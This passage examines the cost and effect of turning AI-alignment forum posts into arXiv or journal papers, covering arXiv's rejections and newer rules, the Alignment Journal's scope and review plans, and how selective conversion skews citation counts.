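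The second was a paper with Issa Rice on why people work on agent foundations. Rice guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for another project. Rice logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim thought he had added another 20 to 60, and put the total at around 150. That is nearly four weeks of full-time work, and at least seven times as long as the post took to write.

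The third was a report on a project that modelled arguments about the risks of advanced AI. The project took at least 1,000 hours and perhaps 3,000, but turning the existing posts into a report took only a few dozen hours of editing and cost about $2,000. The report was made without LaTeX, and its diagrams were screenshots.

| Work | Cost of conversion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | About 100 hours | On arXiv, with 57 citations when Manheim commented |
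| Agent foundations | 89 hours for Rice, perhaps 150 in all | On arXiv, with no citations yet in Google's index |
| Risk-modelling report | A few dozen hours, about $2,000 | On arXiv, with no citations yet in Google's index |
| Neel Nanda's post on grokking | About $200 for LaTeX, before a later rewrite | Two rejections, then an arXiv and conference paper |
| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Payment for conversion scripts, amount not given | Rejection by arXiv, then a deposit on OSF |

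The 57 citations are the best evidence here that converting a post into a paper brings more citations, but some of the researchers who cited the paper might have cited the post if there had been no paper. They may also have cited the paper for material the post lacked. The two papers without citations had been on arXiv for only about a year.

Some of the time spent converting the agent foundations paper went on extra writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered valuable. He saw little value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins. An author who wants only a record that databases count could skip some of this work, though arXiv might then refuse the paper.

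Another commenter suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv, and warned that moderators had told some professors they would reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. But arXiv accepted the agent foundations paper, which took about 170 hours, including the post, by Manheim's and Rice's estimates. So 300 hours is too high to be a minimum, although it may be sensible advice for someone who has never written a paper.

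### Two rejections

Neel Nanda's post explained grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Nanda had taken apart a small model and worked out the method it had learned for clock-style addition, in which the count returns to zero after a fixed point.

Nanda first printed the web page to a PDF and submitted that. ArXiv's moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content they didn't accept. A commenter reported that Thomas Dietterich, one of the moderators, seemed to think well of the analysis and blamed the formatting. Nanda then submitted a properly typeset LaTeX version, and arXiv rejected that too.

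The typesetting doesn't seem to have been the only problem, since arXiv rejected the post a second time and accepted the risk-modelling report without LaTeX. The moderators may have objected to the post's style or structure, but Nanda didn't report a reason for the second rejection.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* appeared on arXiv in January 2023, about five months after the forum post on the same research, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda wrote the paper with four co-authors, and ICLR accepted it that year. Because the paper has a new title and more experiments, a database is unlikely to link it to the post. Anyone counting citations to the research has to search for both.

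Steven Byrnes had less success with *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a series of posts that he turned into a single PDF with hired help. ArXiv refused it without saying why. Byrnes thought the cause might be the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. He put the PDF on OSF instead and was content with that. For counting citations, OSF is a reasonable substitute, but fewer machine learning researchers are likely to find the series there.

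### ArXiv's present rules

A new author on arXiv generally needs an endorsement from an established author in the field. In 2022 an academic email address was sometimes enough to avoid this. In January 2026 arXiv tightened the rule, and newcomers can now skip endorsement only if they have an institutional address and have already been an author on an arXiv paper in the same area. A forum writer with no academic contacts may find getting an endorsement harder than the formatting.

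The rule that matters most for conceptual posts dates from 31 October 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. The same source quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write.

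Posts that report an experiment or prove a theorem shouldn't fall under this rule. Many conceptual posts might, because they argue for a way of thinking about a problem or compare other people's arguments. The agent foundations paper sets out people's reasons for working on the subject, so it could plausibly count as a review or a position paper if Rice and Manheim submitted it today. A journal or conference would then have to accept it before arXiv would, and arXiv would no longer be an easier alternative to peer review.

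Authors wouldn't avoid the rule by choosing another category in the computer science section. The commenter who proposed the 300-hour guideline also advised authors to submit conceptual work to "Computers and Society", but that category is in the same section and has the same rule. The Decoder adds that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they receive similarly large numbers of AI-generated papers.

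Authors who use a chatbot to turn a post into a paper also risk a ban from arXiv. Maruccia (2026), writing for TechSpot, reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if it finds clear evidence that they didn't check AI-generated text. Dietterich gave leftover phrases such as "here is a summary" as an example. After the ban, authors must get work through peer review elsewhere before they can return to arXiv. They can appeal, and authors may still use language models if they check the output.

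### The Alignment Journal

Conceptual and theoretical work could now be published in the Alignment Journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. One of its two managing editors is Jess Riedel, who compiled the 2020 bibliography of AI safety research with Angelica Deibel.

In its first announcement, the Alignment Journal gave priority to work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. This description fits many of the theoretical posts that are left out when only papers are counted. The journal also promised citations, archival records and stable indexing, which forum posts generally lack.

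The Alignment Journal has a narrower scope than its name suggests. Papers should make claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. They must be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. They don't have to be strictly new, so an author could submit a careful synthesis of ideas that have been on LessWrong for years.

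The editors reject some kinds of paper without review, including surveys without deep synthesis, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability results that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The last exclusion would probably cover the logit lens post, which mainly reports what nostalgebraist saw inside GPT-2. A journal can therefore reduce the undercount of theoretical work while doing little for one of the best-known forum contributions to experimental work.

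Speculative philosophy is harder to place in a journal. In the comments on *An Alignment Journal*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, a reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take very abstract work. The editors called this a big question and suggested that someone compile a list of good examples to help make the case.

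#### Whether forum posts are eligible

The journal's published rules don't exclude research that first appeared on a forum. Authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference, but a LessWrong post is neither. Each submission must also be available under its authors' names on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv, so a forum post alone isn't enough, and neither is a copy on OSF or Zenodo.

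arXiv requires some papers to pass peer review before it posts them, and the journal requires a preprint before it reviews them. Together these rules could have kept conceptual papers out of both, but the journal exempts types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't permit. Authors have to explain this when they submit.

#### How review works

In an earlier plan, the Alignment Journal proposed paying reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper. One suggested formula was

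$$\text{pay} = q(100 + 20n) + 100w + 300a$$

where *n* is the number of pages, *w* is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline, and *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. The last term adds $300 if the reviewer writes the summary that appears with the paper. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

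The plan was for donors to cover these costs, so authors would pay no fee. Reviewers would stay anonymous during the review, but the journal would normally name them if it accepted the paper. Any researcher can volunteer to review a paper listed on the website, which may help when only a few people know a strand of forum research.

The published summaries could also help people trace ideas, because reviewers should explain how a paper relates to earlier work. The organisers tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where one reviewer called a paper on wide neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Another conference paper, by Abram Demski, credits Wei Dai with proposing updateless decision theory in 2009, which Dai did in a LessWrong post. Demski dates the first published proofs of a key property of the theory to 2025, so a database that lacked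 Dai's post could make the theory look 16 years younger than it is.

The journal plans to give every paper a DOI, which should make it easy for OpenAlex to index them, but Scopus and Web of Science may not cover the journal for some time. The editors also hope that fast review will prevent "citation fragmentation", in which different versions of the same work collect separate citations. Fast review would help with preprints and journal versions, but it can't recover citations to a post from five years earlier.

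#### Its first submissions

The Alignment Journal's organisers hoped to take initial submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission. In late October, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review. One paper had one of the two reviewers it needed, another had two of three, and the other two papers had none.

One of the four, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI and focuses on their limitations. It looks like the sort of paper that arXiv's computer science section no longer accepts before peer review. Another, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, presents a mathematical model of what its abstract calls a common fear in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for that fear in his 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, so a reader who relied on the new paper to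 date the idea would place it about 17 years too late. Even a journal designed for alignment research will often publish ideas long after they first appeared, so its papers need to cite the original posts.

### Whether researchers should publish formally

In a 2023 Alignment Forum post, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, argued for formal publication. Some researchers said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, but he answered that they couldn't know who else might contribute, especially as interest in safety was growing. When they said they were too busy to write papers, he suggested that funders might have to require work that outsiders could easily assess.

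Krueger also offered the more cynical explanation that unpublished research protects its authors from competition, because newcomers have to approach them to learn about it and more experienced researchers are less likely to find its mistakes. Commenters objected that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. One thought it much more likely that people exaggerated the drawbacks of formal publication because they found it boring and frustrating. Krueger said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, only describing the effect of their choices.

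The strongest disagreement was about what else researchers could do with the time. One commenter, whose own work drew on neuroscience, thought that writing conference papers would halve the technical research some people did, or worse if the need to publish changed what they chose to study. The commenter had no peer-reviewed papers on alignment but was confident that more neuroscientists knew the work than would have if the same outreach time had gone into papers. Neuroscientists had sometimes remarked that the commenter might be the first person outside their own circle, apart from the referees, to read one of their papers in detail.

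Manheim replied that few people are so active in contacting other researchers, and that early-career researchers without a PhD have more need of a recognised record. He also argued that authors judge the costs badly because most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people. In symbols, an author who considers only their own interests will publish if

$$b > c$$

where *b* is the author's benefit and *c* the author's cost. Publishing is worthwhile for the field if

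$$b + B > c + C$$

where *B* is the benefit to everyone else and *C* is what everyone else loses because the author has less time for research. Manheim thinks *B* is large and that authors ignore it. The commenter with the neuroscience background thinks *C* is large too. The thread contains no measurements of either, and both are likely to vary with the author and the project.

The two sides also disagreed about feedback. Manheim believed referees would quickly demolish some forum research as incomplete or as a repeat of work its authors didn't know about. The Alignment Journal similarly complains that forum posts rarely get deep expert review unless they are very popular. But open comments can do some of a referee's work. Commenters improved nostalgebraist's post and later pointed out the older paper by Kao and colleagues, though a good referee might have found that paper before publication.

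Manheim endorsed arXiv as a compromise, because a preprint gets many of the benefits of a paper without the delay of review, though it also gets less feedback. Since October 2025, computer science position papers can no longer avoid review this way.

One participant proposed building a journal out of the Alignment Forum by paying people to write good reviews of posts. Posts would keep their original dates and open discussion, but databases would have nothing new to count unless the forum also added DOIs and formal reference lists.

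### How conversion creates a new bias

Every converted post makes the databases more complete, but it can make comparisons between ideas less fair. Suppose tern and another forum user, wren, each publish a post in January 2020, and 100 papers have used each idea by the end of 2025. Wren never writes a paper, but tern posts a paper version on arXiv in January 2022, and 70 of the 100 papers that used tern's idea cite it.

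| | Tern's idea | Wren's idea |
|---|---|---|
| First public text | January 2020 | January 2020 |
| Papers using the idea | 100 | 100 |
| Earliest record by its author in OpenAlex | January 2022 | None |
| Citations in OpenAlex | 70 | 0 |

Before tern's paper, both ideas had zero citations, and a careful reader might have suspected that something was missing. Afterwards, tern's 70 citations look normal and wren's idea looks like a failure. The database also dates tern's idea two years late. Tern can cite the original post and its date in the paper, but that corrects the error only for readers who open the paper.

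Some writers can convert their posts more easily than others. Rice worked with Manheim, who had published papers before, and Nanda had four co-authors. A writer with a full-time job elsewhere may not have 150 hours to spare, and one who uses a pseudonym may have to reveal their identity to an endorser. Many people who wrote early posts have since moved on. The posts that stay uncounted are therefore more likely to be old, conceptual or by people outside institutions.

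Someone other than the author could do the conversion, as commenters in both discussions suggested. One commenter thought a single person could convert the best posts with less effort than if each author had to learn the process. That person would still need the authors' permission and would have to choose which posts to convert. If they chose by karma, the databases would mostly gain posts that were already famous.

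Comparing the citations of posts with and without papers would also be a poor way to estimate the value of conversion, because authors tend to convert their most promising work, and those ideas might have spread further anyway. A better test would pair each converted post with an unconverted one of similar age, subject and karma, then use a full-text search to count the papers that used each idea before and after the conversion date. If use of the converted ideas grew faster than use of the unconverted ones after that date, the papers probably helped them spread. If only the recorded citations grew, conversion mainly made existing influence visible.
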